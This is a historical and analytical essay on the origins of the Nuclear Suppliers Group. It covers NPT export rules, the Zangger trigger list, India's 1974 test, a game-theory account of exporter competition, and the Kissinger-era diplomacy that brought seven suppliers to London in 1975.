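# The founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and export restraint on sensitive nuclear technology

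## What did nuclear exporters have to control, and what rules bound them before 1974?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an informal association of governments whose industries export nuclear reactors, fuel and related equipment. Its members agree on conditions of sale meant to keep goods bought for electricity or research out of weapons programmes, and each government applies those conditions through its own export licences. The group is not based on a treaty. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began it in 1975 with secret meetings in London, hence its early nickname, the London Club. In 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporters already had some rules by then. To judge those rules, one has to know which nuclear goods bring a buyer close to a bomb.

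### From uranium ore to weapons material

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, so a plant must first raise that share, a step called enrichment. One method is to spin uranium gas in very fast centrifuges, which separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Another plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel rods. During the rods' several years in the reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent rods unless somebody chops them up, dissolves them in acid and separates it chemically, a step called reprocessing.

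Stewart (2025) points out in *Finally a functional regime*, a history of the NSG drawn from British archives, that enrichment and reprocessing are the two pathways to a bomb, because weapons need either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Weapons designers want uranium with about 90 per cent uranium-235, far more than any ordinary power reactor uses. But the same centrifuges can produce uranium for either use, and well over half of the separation work is done by the time uranium reaches reactor grade. The owner of a plant built for reactor fuel can make weapons uranium by connecting the machines differently or by feeding the product through again.

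A power reactor gives its owner much less ability to make a bomb. A large one produces some 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, and about 8 kilograms is enough for a first bomb, but the owner needs a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Until then it stays in a limited number of large, highly radioactive fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count and nobody can remove unnoticed.

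Some types of reactor suit a weapons programme better than others. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. A country with heavy water and a uranium mine can therefore make plutonium without an enrichment plant. For this reason exporters later grouped heavy-water production with enrichment and reprocessing as "sensitive technology".

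### Two kinds of safeguards

Suppliers rarely wanted to stop selling, but they wanted assurance about how their exports would be used. They came to rely for this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna whose statute took effect in 1957. Its safeguards use accounting and inspection to try to detect the diversion of nuclear material. The agency's rules from the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), begin by describing peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the making of weapons material. Joining the agency does not oblige a country to accept inspectors. According to *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013), each state has to consent, normally by signing a separate agreement, and the type of agreement determines how much the inspectors may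 see.

A country might buy a power reactor from abroad and also build its own small enrichment plant, supplied by its own uranium mine. Under item-specific safeguards, the agreement covers the imported reactor, its fuel, and the plutonium that forms in the fuel. Inspectors could follow that plutonium even if the government sent the spent fuel to be reprocessed. But the enrichment plant falls outside the agreement because it uses nothing from the supplier, so the government can produce uranium for weapons there while inspectors find no violations at the reactor. The import may even help the enrichment project by training engineers and, if the reactor comes with its own fuel, leaving domestic uranium free for the uninspected plant.

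Full-scope safeguards close that gap in principle. The same government would have to report all the nuclear material in the country and list every nuclear facility, including those under construction, and the IAEA would check that the declaration was complete as well as accurate. A secret enrichment plant would then be a violation, whereas under an item-specific agreement inspectors have no authority over it.

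### What the 1968 treaty asked of sellers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All others are non-nuclear-weapon states, and those that join the treaty renounce nuclear explosives and accept full-scope safeguards under Article III.1.

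Under Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (UNODA text), each party undertakes not to provide two kinds of goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The first is nuclear material itself, either "source material" (thorium and natural or depleted uranium) or "special fissionable material" (plutonium and enriched uranium). The second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material. The treaty does not list such equipment or include a mechanism for policing sellers, and Rockwood notes that the IAEA does not verify whether exporters comply.

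The article's closing words could be read in two ways. They forbid sales unless the material is subject to "the safeguards required by this Article", and the safeguards that Article III.1 requires are full-scope. On a strict reading, no party could sell a reactor to a country that kept other plants closed to inspectors. Exporters chose the narrower reading, under which the safeguards had to cover only the goods sold and the material made with them. The result was rather perverse, because a country that joined the treaty had to open all its nuclear activities to inspection, while a country that refused to join could buy the same reactor and open only that reactor.

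The treaty also contained promises to buyers. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Article III.3 adds that safeguards should avoid hampering economic or technological development. Neither article makes an exception for enrichment or reprocessing, so a developing country that had signed the treaty could reasonably argue that suppliers owed it cooperation in those fields too.

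The treaty lists information in Article IV among the things that parties should share, but not in Article III.2 among the things that need safeguards. Drawings, training, and a licence to copy a design therefore fell outside the export rule. The treaty does not explain the omission, but it is probably because safeguards rely on weighing, sampling and counting, which cannot be done to know-how. Officials had also doubted for years that they could control it. The National Security Archive's *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), the declassified record of a meeting of five Western suppliers in London that year, shows that the Canadian delegate worried that an industrial country with its own uranium might buy a reactor design and so escape safeguards altogether. The British and American delegates replied that controlling the export of information was impracticable. The Canadian worry was sound, because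 a country that has learned to build a reprocessing plant can build one at home, and an item-specific agreement will cover that plant only if its terms include copied facilities.

### Suppliers' groups before 1974

The 1959 meeting was part of a longer series of attempts by exporters to agree among themselves. The United States kept atomic technology secret until 1953, when President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech proposed an international agency to promote and oversee civilian nuclear energy. The speech led Washington to declassify much of the technology, and commercial sales followed. At first, each seller set its own terms. The five governments that met in London (Australia, Canada, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States) recognized that all Western suppliers would have to apply a common standard if safeguards were to be effective and the countries demanding them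 were not to lose business. Each of the five reserved the right to reconsider whether to safeguard its own exports at all if a "common front" proved impossible.

The five drafted an early list of goods that should never be exported without safeguards: natural uranium, fissile material, complete reactors and enrichment plants. They could not agree on heavy water. They left fuel reprocessing plants off the list, although safeguards would apply once such a plant handled safeguarded material. According to the record, they aimed to buy time in the hope of an agreement between East and West, and did not claim that the system would be foolproof. They wanted to approach France next, without delay.

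In the 1960s this effort grew into what became known as the Western Suppliers Group. According to Stewart, the United States organised the first meeting after India, which already had a Canadian research reactor, began looking for a power reactor. The group gave its members a shared understanding of the problem but no coordinated system of controls. France, in particular, insisted on continuing to decide each export case by case.

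The NPT placed a legal duty on the exporters who joined it, but it did not specify which equipment counted as "especially designed or prepared". Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that had joined the treaty or expected to do so met informally in Vienna to settle this. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the meetings, and the group became known as the Zangger Committee. Its second task, according to the Zangger Committee's *History*, was to settle export procedures "on a basis of fair commercial competition", meaning that no member should win orders by imposing weaker conditions on the buyer. Members made decisions by consensus and agreed that these would not be legally binding. Instead, each government would declare that it intended to follow the understandings and would apply them through its own export controls.

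The committee reached consensus in 1972, with agreement across the Cold War divide. A summary of a British file, *Pages 4-9 from FCO 551200* (2023), describes Soviet officials going through the list with American counterparts in early 1973 and proposing additions. The first ten governments did not notify the IAEA until 22 August 1974, three months after the Indian test. The IAEA circulated their letters and two memoranda in September.

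The NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) lists three conditions for a sale to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT. The buyer could not divert the supplied material, or material produced or used in the facility that received the goods, to nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive. The IAEA had to apply safeguards. The buyer could not re-export the goods to another such state unless that state accepted safeguards on them. People called the committee's list the trigger list because an order for any item on it triggered these conditions.

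The list in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) runs to only a few pages. It names reactors and their main parts, such as pressure vessels, control rods and fuelling machines; heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite above certain quantities; plants for making and reprocessing fuel; and equipment for separating uranium isotopes. For reprocessing, apart from complete plants, the committee thought that only two pieces of equipment qualified "in the present state of technology": remotely operated machines for chopping up spent fuel, and specially shaped tanks for dissolving it without starting a chain reaction. Plants for producing heavy water were missing until 1978, as was technical know-how. The first list did include enrichment and reprocessing equipment, so historians who write that it left out these technologies are right only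 about the know-how.

The larger weakness was that the committee's authority came from the NPT, which France, one of the main exporters, had refused to sign. West Germany had not yet ratified the treaty, and along with the Netherlands it sent the IAEA a separate letter accepting the same memoranda but not mentioning any commitment under the NPT. Charles Van Doren, an American arms-control official whom Stewart quotes, later told the British that it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions without tying them to the NPT.

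### India's test and the gaps it exposed

On 18 May 1974 India set off an underground nuclear explosion in the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had agreed to supply in 1955 and that ran on heavy water from the United States. Canada made the deal before the IAEA existed, and no agency inspectors monitored the reactor. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) judges the safeguards in the supply agreements weak, as they consisted largely of an Indian promise of peaceful use. India had not joined the NPT and had no full-scope safeguards. Washington had told India in 1970 that it would not regard an explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as a peaceful use, whatever its purpose, according to a State Department cable written on the day of the test (Schneider,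 *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, 1974). India interpreted the agreement differently.

The trigger list that governments published that summer would have covered another sale like CIRUS. It included the reactor and the heavy water, called for IAEA inspection, and banned use in "other nuclear explosive devices", which left no room to argue that peaceful explosions were allowed. But it applied only to future sales by governments that had accepted it, so a buyer could still turn to France, which had not.

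The list also placed no conditions on the rest of a buyer's programme. India could keep importing reactors under item-specific safeguards while it separated plutonium from other reactors that were not inspected, and any other country outside the treaty could do the same.

The rules also did not prohibit selling the most dangerous plants. A supplier could sell a whole reprocessing plant to a country with no evident civilian need for one and, if it attached IAEA safeguards, comply fully with both the NPT and the Zangger understandings. Some officials in Washington had noticed this before India's test. In a report of 25 March 1974, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), an interagency committee proposed talks with the other suppliers of enrichment and reprocessing technology about new constraints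 on its export. The committee also warned that suppliers might abandon the trigger list if they seriously feared that France would sell the same items without safeguards.

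## Why do competing exporters undercut one another's restraint?

The committee that reported in Washington in March 1974 feared that looser French terms would lead the other suppliers to abandon theirs. A supplier can abandon its own terms even if it would much prefer that nobody sold. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows why with two suppliers and a few numbers.

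### A sale that both suppliers regret

Suppose a government wants a reprocessing plant and two countries, A and B, can build one. The business yields a profit of 4. A lone seller keeps all of it, and if both sell, they earn 2 each. Once the buyer can separate plutonium, each supplier loses 3 in security, whoever sold the plant.

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B 1 |
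| A sells | A 1, B −3 | A −1, B −1 |

If exporter B refuses to sell, exporter A gets 1 by selling and 0 by refusing. If B sells, the buyer will have its plutonium anyway, and A loses 1 by selling too and taking half the business, or 3 by refusing. A does better by selling in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both sell and lose 1 each, although both would prefer that neither sold. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

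The same dilemma can arise with other values of the profit, π, and the security cost to each supplier, c. A lone seller gets π − c, two sellers get π/2 − c each, and a supplier that stays out while the other sells gets −c. The dilemma arises when π is greater than c, so that a lone sale is worthwhile, and c is greater than π/2, so that two sellers end up worse off than if both had refused. If c were greater than π, each supplier would be willing to refuse if it trusted the other to do the same. If c were less than π/2, both would be better off selling than refusing, so neither would want an agreement to refuse.

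Suppliers meet again over later orders, which gives them a way out. Suppose that a new buyer appears in every round, and that both suppliers refuse until one of them sells, after which both sell for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a supplier puts on the next round compared with this one. A supplier that keeps refusing gets 0 in every round. One that breaks ranks gets π − c now and π/2 − c in each later round, and those later rounds together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times π/2 − c. Breaking ranks does not pay if

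(π − c) + δ/(1 − δ) × (π/2 − c) ≤ 0,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ 2(π − c)/π.

With a profit of 4 and a cost of 3, the threshold is 0.5. A profit of 5 at the same cost would raise the threshold to 0.8, so restraint is hardest to maintain when orders are most lucrative.

The weight a government puts on the future, δ, depends on its patience and on how often such buyers appear. If a government values each year at 95 per cent of the one before and a buyer appears every ten years, δ is about 0.6, which is enough for restraint in the example. If a buyer appears only every fifteen years, δ falls to about 0.46 and the government sells. The threat of permanent retaliation is also not fully credible, because carrying it out lowers the injured supplier's payoff by 1 a round. Both suppliers would gain by forgiving the breach and resuming restraint, and a supplier that expects forgiveness has less reason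 to hold back in the first place.

### Hidden sales and outside sellers

This assumes that a breach is discovered at once. If it stays hidden for two rounds, the cheat collects the lone seller's gain twice before retaliation begins, so δ² must be at least one half, which requires a δ of at least about 0.71. If it stays hidden for five rounds, δ must be at least about 0.87.

Suppliers must also agree on what each has sold or offered. One country may sell a laboratory that its rival mistakes for a small reprocessing plant, or a customer may falsely claim that another supplier has offered easier terms. A supplier that retaliates by mistake ends the restraint both had kept. Suppliers that consult before a sale can ask one another what is being sold and on what terms.

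Britain found that persuading other suppliers to control their exports was slow without regular meetings. As early as 1976 it had information that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Most inverters have ordinary industrial uses, but some reach the high frequencies that centrifuges need. Stewart recounts that after the London Club stopped meeting in 1977, British officials approached other governments one by one, starting with five countries they believed made such inverters and then six more that might. In October 1978 an official at the Department of Trade, who disliked controlling a product with so many innocent uses, agreed to control inverters. He thought it essential that Britain persuade the other possible suppliers to control them too.

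A third seller outside the agreement does more harm than a slow investigation. Suppose it always sells. If A and B still refuse, each loses 3 without preventing the sale. If both join in, the three share the profit of 4, and A and B lose only about 1.7 each. Open competition is then better for them than joint refusal, so the threat of returning to it deters neither from selling. An outsider that can build only a poor plant, or can reach only a few buyers, does less damage, because the members' refusal still keeps the technology from everyone else.

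### A cartel with nothing to share out

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes the suppliers' group as a cartel, which fits in that members agree to limit what they sell. But members of a price cartel, such as oil producers, join because holding back some output lets them sell the rest for more. If an outsider sells a little oil, the price falls slightly. Suppliers that withhold reprocessing plants, however, earn nothing from the plants they do not sell. Scarcity may still raise the price a determined buyer will pay, but only a member that breaks the agreement or a supplier outside the group collects it.

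One sale can also do most of the damage, since a weapons programme may need only one plant. This makes it harder to judge how well such a cartel works. Gheorghe notes that after 1991 few buyers dared deal with sellers outside the NSG, and treats North Korea and Iran, which both obtained Pakistani enrichment technology, as exceptions that demonstrate the group's strength. Losing two customers would matter little to a price cartel, but North Korea became a nuclear-weapon state and Iran came close to being able to build a weapon.

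Buyers cannot easily tell the two kinds of cartel apart. Countries that refuse to sell enrichment plants usually still sell enriched fuel, and the refusal protects that business whatever the motive. According to Stewart, the wish not to look like a cartel influenced some members in the 1970s and again when the group reconvened in the 1990s.

Suppliers can agree on common conditions of sale more easily than on refusing sales. If every seller demands the same inspections, none loses an order by demanding them, and all can still compete on price. In September 1975, French officials were willing to harmonise the rules so that no supplier used weak ones to gain a commercial advantage, but they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that restricted strategic exports to communist countries.

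### The market around 1974

Through the 1960s, the American firms Westinghouse and General Electric won most export orders for power reactors, though Britain and Canada sold some too. The United States was even stronger in fuel, since its government's three enrichment plants supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for power reactors outside the communist countries. It could attach conditions to that fuel without consulting anyone.

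By 1974 European manufacturers had caught up. The German companies Siemens and AEG had combined their reactor businesses in 1969 as Kraftwerk Union, which was soon exporting reactors of its own design. The French company Framatome built Westinghouse designs under licence. It gained a large home market in 1974, when the French government responded to the oil crisis by planning to start thirteen big reactors within two years. Both companies also wanted foreign orders, and Iran turned to each for two reactors.

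In the same year the United States weakened its own position as a fuel supplier. The capacity of its enrichment plants was fully committed, so the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran them, stopped accepting requests for new long-term contracts and then reclassified almost half of the requests it already held as conditional. Foreign utilities that had planned on American fuel could no longer be sure of getting it. The Soviet Union had begun to sell enrichment to Western Europe. Two European consortia, Urenco and the French-led Eurodif, were preparing to compete, but their large plants were years away. A government could now give a respectable commercial reason for wanting its own enrichment plant, and in 1975 Brazil ordered one from West Germany. In the example's terms, the shortage raised π, and it also deprived Washington of a means of pressure.

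By then, Gheorghe finds, sellers and buyers regularly did business across the Cold War divide. The Soviet Union was negotiating to supply power plants to Finland and Japan and highly enriched uranium to West Germany. Romania, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia looked for help from the West as well as the Soviet Union. France hoped to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea.

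A buyer with several possible suppliers can ask for easier conditions as well as a lower price. India had done this since the early 1950s under Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic energy commission. After signing a cooperation agreement with France in 1951, India indicated that two other governments, which it did not name, would probably take part. A British official worried that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain provided the design for a research reactor that was better than the French one and gave India more control over the technology. That July Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow just as the Americans were arranging to set up another reactor near Bombay. Gheorghe adds that a seller negotiating alone with a customer feels the same pressure, because it knows the customer could go elsewhere.

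### Why did rivals ever cooperate?

Ian Stewart traces the competition to the start of the nuclear trade. In a summary of his book *International Nuclear Export Controls and Nonproliferation* (Stewart, 2021), he argues that governments failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, then went ahead with Atoms for Peace without an effective system of control. Suppliers competed because no higher authority could restrain them. *The Non-proliferation Collective Action Problem* (2021) calls their later attempts to fix the system "inherently limited". The record of the 1959 London meeting supports Stewart, since the five governments there already saw that no seller could maintain strict safeguards alone. But this problem had existed since the trade began, so it cannot by itself explain why suppliers made more progress in 1975 than in 1959.

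Gheorghe argues that only great powers can force suppliers to restrain their exports, and that they succeed when there are few of them and their rivalry is mild. The theory therefore predicts rapid proliferation in the early Cold War, a slowdown once relations between the superpowers improved, and very little while the United States was the only great power. This matches the number of countries that acquired nuclear weapons, which was seven between 1945 and 1974 and two between 1975 and 1990. After that, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave its weapons up. With several great powers in rivalry again, Gheorghe expects the suppliers' cartel to weaken.

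The count fits other explanations too. In *Article Review 136* (Early, 2020), the political scientist Bryan Early attributes the decline to the growth of treaties and norms against proliferation, or to suppliers learning from India's test which goods were unsafe to share. These explanations are hard to tell apart from Gheorghe's because India's test and the improvement in superpower relations came at about the same time. Early points out that a sharp rise in enrichment and reprocessing sales over the next decade or two would support Gheorghe. The dates are also a problem, because Gheorghe treats all of 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild rivalry, although it includes the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tension of the early 1980s. The superpowers kept cooperating against proliferation throughout, which suggests that the intensity of their rivalry mattered less than the theory requires.

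Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the NPT was partly a bargain that most countries wanted and partly a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Most countries willingly gave up the bomb, they argue, because they preferred a world in which few had it. That left few enough holdouts for the superpowers to bear the burden of coercing them. Washington and Moscow had to do this together, since either could otherwise have exploited the other's restraint. They became willing to do so in the 1960s, after France and China had shown how difficult an ally with its own bomb could be.

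In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the last step of this argument. He thinks the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other and because Moscow feared a West German bomb above all. He also cites research showing that the Soviet Union refrained from criticising India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. On that evidence, the superpowers did collude, but other interests could override their collusion.

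Kroenig (2009) argues in *Exporting the Bomb* that the spread of nuclear weapons threatens powerful states more than weak ones, whereas all the accounts above treat it simply as a danger that suppliers would like to avoid. A supplier, in his view, is more likely to help when the buyer's bomb would constrain an enemy and less likely when it would threaten the supplier itself. He studied state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material and fuel-cycle plants between 1951 and 2000 and found no support for economic explanations, though IGERT, the American training programme that funded his doctoral work, attributes a small influence to economic factors in a summary.

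This finding is compatible with commercial competition. If nearly every exporter wants orders, that desire may push all of them to sell, but it cannot explain why only some sold sensitive technology. Kroenig does undermine the assumption that both suppliers in the example face a loss of 3. Suppose that B is a middling power far from the buyer, and that its loss is only 1. When both sell, B now gains 1, which is more than it gets from joint refusal. B therefore no longer faces a dilemma, and A cannot persuade it to hold back by threatening open competition. A has to press B in some other way, or pay it.

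The United States tried to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant from France. South Korea also wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada. Gheorghe presents the case as a success for the cartel. American officials first offered South Korea a share in a multinational reprocessing centre, but saw that this gave South Korea another supplier to bargain with, so they turned to the suppliers instead. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and Washington threatened to cut off funding for the reactors it had already sold and to end all nuclear trade. By January 1976, when the London Club adopted its guidelines, South Korea was starting to back down. The French sale broke no existing rule, because the plant would have been under IAEA safeguards, and France agreed to withdraw only if it was compensated.

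## How did seven rival exporters come to agree in London?

Before India's test, officials in Washington already had a plan for talks with other nuclear exporters. The interagency report of March 1974 went to the White House on 5 April, six weeks before the explosion. On 3 June Henry Kissinger, secretary of state and national security adviser, passed on President Nixon's approval in *National Security Decision Memorandum 255*, which does not mention India (Kissinger, 1974). He told the agencies to consult present and potential suppliers, and gave them four aims: guidelines for guarding weapons-usable material, common principles for selling enrichment technology, stricter terms or no sale where there were special hazards, and multinational plants for enrichment, fuel-making and reprocessing.

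After the test, Kissinger took up the matter himself. A staff paper of 11 July proposed a forum for exporters to develop common policies. On 2 August, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, he decided to pursue the idea, starting with Moscow and Paris. He did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", because he thought any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened America. His reasoning is nearly the opposite of Kroenig's theory that proliferation worries powerful states most. Kissinger wanted the other exporters to share the work, though he expected Washington to lead it in the end.

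Later that month his advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states. He chose the quiet meeting, probably because a small group would be easier to manage and more likely to agree. Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany.

In November 1974 the six received an American paper with five points, which Stewart reproduces. It suggested that suppliers should:

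1. cooperate with non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use;
2. supply nuclear goods only under IAEA safeguards, with suitable provisions on how long these lasted and on nuclear material produced with the goods;
3. show "special restraint" in supplying weapons-grade material and the equipment or technology for enrichment and reprocessing;
4. require physical protection of materials and plants;
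5. consider stringent conditions on sensitive exports to places where they would add to the risk of conflict or instability.

In October, American officials had drafted a more explicit version of the third point for talks with the Soviet Union. It included full-scope safeguards and multinational plants under special restraint. The United States therefore began by asking for full-scope safeguards, at least in countries buying sensitive technology.

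### Why the others waited for France

By 21 December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to come. West Germany would come if all the key suppliers did, so its attendance depended on France. Japan had not replied, and the Americans thought it unlikely to join without France either. A French refusal would probably have left only the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union, without France and West Germany, the two countries then negotiating to sell reprocessing plants.

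Kissinger's advisers thought France had its own reasons to cooperate. New nuclear powers would lower its standing as one of the few countries with nuclear weapons, and new enrichment plants abroad would compete with those it was paying for at home. France also relied on the United States for highly enriched uranium. The advisers did not know that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had become more worried about proliferation than his predecessors had been.

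French officials told the Americans that they feared entering a "cartel" of nuclear haves, finding themselves "isolated" at a conference, or looking like a "renegade" if they held out. Staying away would avoid the first two dangers but risk the third. They also questioned the wording of the five points. The U.S. Embassy in Paris (1974) reported that at talks there that November, the French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt asked whether Washington meant to rule out safeguards run by the supplier and buyer themselves.

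When President Ford met Giscard in Martinique in December, he asked that France take part. The Americans hoped for a meeting in February and first suggested Paris, but the French preferred London, according to a summary of a British file, *Pages 39-40 from FCO 66751* (2023). By the end of February, France had still not answered. The Americans grew more anxious as West Germany's negotiations with Brazil advanced, because they thought the safeguards in that deal were too loose and wanted a forum to discuss them. When French officials said that any agreement would be the "least common denominator", George Vest, who ran the State Department's politico-military bureau, replied that this was in the nature of such exercises.

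### What Kissinger promised

On 7 April 1975 the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, agreed to attend an exploratory meeting and asked for assurances. Kissinger gave the French ambassador a written reply on 18 April, which the State Department (1975) cabled to its embassy in Paris the next day. He accepted that suppliers would reach understandings only by common agreement. The meetings would be confidential and informal, and Washington did not envisage a formal institution to enforce the results.

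The third assurance, that decisions would not be retroactive, mattered a great deal to France, which was about to conclude the sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea and was negotiating another with Pakistan. Kissinger accepted the principle only "as a general rule" and added that specific situations might warrant special consideration, so his assurance was more qualified than most summaries of the letter suggest. The reservation had little practical effect, because the suppliers could use it only by common agreement and France could refuse.

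Before the group's first meeting, Kissinger conceded more to France than a consensus rule requires. Members of a consensus group can still press a reluctant one, but he told Sauvagnargues that suppliers should decide by mutual accord and without "exerting pressures" on individual members. He said he would take fully into account what France had said about the limits of its commitments. He also allowed for exceptions to the commitments, or release from them, and agreed that nobody should discriminate against France for staying outside the NPT. Under these terms, the group could be no stricter than France wished.

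His staff did not want to test those limits. Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott (1975) advised him in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, a briefing for a meeting on 19 April, to seek no commitments in London, "so as not to scare anyone away". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and some State Department bureaus wanted strong action to stop the French and West German reprocessing sales, but Sonnenfeldt and his colleagues thought badgering the sellers would endanger the whole effort. They also advised against arguing that the plants made no economic sense, since rivals might suspect the United States of trying to take their business.

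The United States was considering a nuclear deal of its own with Iran, which wanted the right to reprocess. Kissinger discussed the deal that day while chairing the Verification Panel, an interagency committee. "Well, if we don't sell it to them, the French will," he said, according to the minutes. He preferred that nobody build national reprocessing plants, and proposed stalling Iran until he knew whether the suppliers could agree on multinational ones. If they could not, he was inclined to let the deal go forward.

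### The first meeting

The seven first met on 23 April 1975, although William Burr, the historian who edited the National Security Archive's collection, gives the date as 25 April. Kissinger's letter names 23 April, and another British file summary, *Pages 5-7 from FCO 66751* (2023), records that London offered that day with the 24th in reserve. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, written after the talks, reports that they took place on 23 April.

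The seven agreed that buyers should promise not to make nuclear explosives with what they bought, accept IAEA safeguards on it, protect it physically and attach the same conditions if they passed it on. Suppliers could use other safeguards in special cases after consulting the rest, which partly met Goldschmidt's point. The seven were also willing to consult in pairs about exports to unstable regions.

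The seven exporters disagreed about enrichment and reprocessing. France did not object to multinational ownership of such plants, but it would not require buyers to accept safeguards on their entire fuel cycle as a condition of sale. West Germany generally supported France. The other exporters feared being undercut. Elliott and Lodal wrote that these countries would not accept conditions "more stringent than the French will accept", whatever they thought of the conditions themselves.

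The participants asked the Americans to draft a new paper for June. Washington based it on the strongest conditions it thought France could accept, and so dropped full-scope safeguards from the draft. It instead proposed four conditions for sensitive plants. Supplier and buyer would agree on where the buyer could reprocess and store nuclear material. The buyer could not enrich uranium to weapons grade without the supplier's written consent. The plants would be multinationally owned, and the supplier would help run them. Any copy of a plant would be subject to the same restraints as the original.

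The condition on copies dealt with a gap in the NPT's export rule, which did not cover know-how. The Verification Panel Working Group's draft applied the condition both to equipment and to unpublished technology for designing, building and running certain plants.

### The dispute over full-scope safeguards

Canada, whose reactor had produced India's plutonium, argued most strongly for full-scope safeguards and coined the term. Its proposal would have extended inspections to the plants that the trigger list left uninspected. It would also have ended the advantage of staying outside the NPT, which Kissinger's staff expected treaty members to complain about.

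France replied that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". The description was fair, because Article III.1 of the treaty requires the same inspections. The aim in London was for every major supplier to set the same condition, and buyers could then no longer avoid it by buying elsewhere, as they could with an ordinary condition of sale. France had refused to sign the treaty and did not want to help force it on others.

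By the summer France was fairly isolated on full-scope safeguards. Before the third meeting, in September, British officials believed that four of the seven suppliers favoured them and that two more would go along if France did. The officials looked for something France might accept and explored an idea known as "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. If a country reprocessed spent fuel from an imported reactor in a plant it had built itself, inspectors could enter that plant and any other reactor the country then fuelled with the plutonium.

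Such a rule might spread safeguards through most of a country's nuclear industry, but a government that wanted a bomb could still keep the imported and domestic parts separate.

French officials had a narrower version in mind. According to U.S. Embassy London (1975), they argued that full-scope safeguards were alien to their philosophy, but that a traditional reading of contamination would achieve "the practical equivalent". They meant safeguards on any material produced in exported facilities, which item-specific agreements already largely provided. An official letter of August 1975, quoted by Stewart, suggests that contamination was partly a tactic, since the French might find the broader version almost as unattractive as the Canadian proposal once they saw everything it implied, and settle for full-scope safeguards only on buyers of sensitive technology.

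In a second memorandum before the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal gave Kissinger the option of siding openly with Canada. Washington would insist on full-scope safeguards, supplier participation in running sensitive plants, and a ban on selling such plants to dangerous areas. Elliott and Lodal thought the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany, but they advised against it. American nuclear exports gave Washington little leverage over either country, Washington had promised not to isolate France, and the talks might collapse.

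France had asked the United States for easier CoCom rules on selling reactors to communist countries, relief from American controls over French firms that built under American licences, and a change in the rules on uranium left over from Soviet enrichment. It hoped to sell the Soviet Union between six and twelve power reactors. But Washington had already promised to consider these requests sympathetically to get France to London, so it could hardly use them as leverage again. Ford had also committed himself to most of a programme of special nuclear assistance to France, and withdrawing it would have reversed his policy.

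Elliott and Lodal knew the compromise would allow West Germany's deal with Brazil and the French arrangements with South Korea and Pakistan to proceed. They still called the likely agreement a significant accomplishment, because a year earlier they had not known whether France would apply any safeguards. *Eight Lost Years* attributes the limits of American policy in these years partly to the spread of power away from the United States and the continuing importance of containing the Soviet Union. The September advice supports the first explanation, although Kissinger's promises in April had unnecessarily weakened American leverage.

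Canada gave way after the September meeting. When Kissinger visited Ottawa on 15 October, Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau still seemed interested in full-scope safeguards and complained of "crass business interests" that treated proliferation as insoluble and kept selling.

### Why the Soviet Union took part

Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had exchanged notes on nuclear exports in August and September 1974. In the talks that followed, according to the Ford Library's *Nuclear Export Controls and Non-Proliferation*, the Americans set out to persuade Moscow that a suppliers' conference was the best way to proceed. They wondered how the Soviets would feel about being the only communist government among American allies, and planned to describe the seven countries as the nucleus of a larger group that could include Soviet allies.

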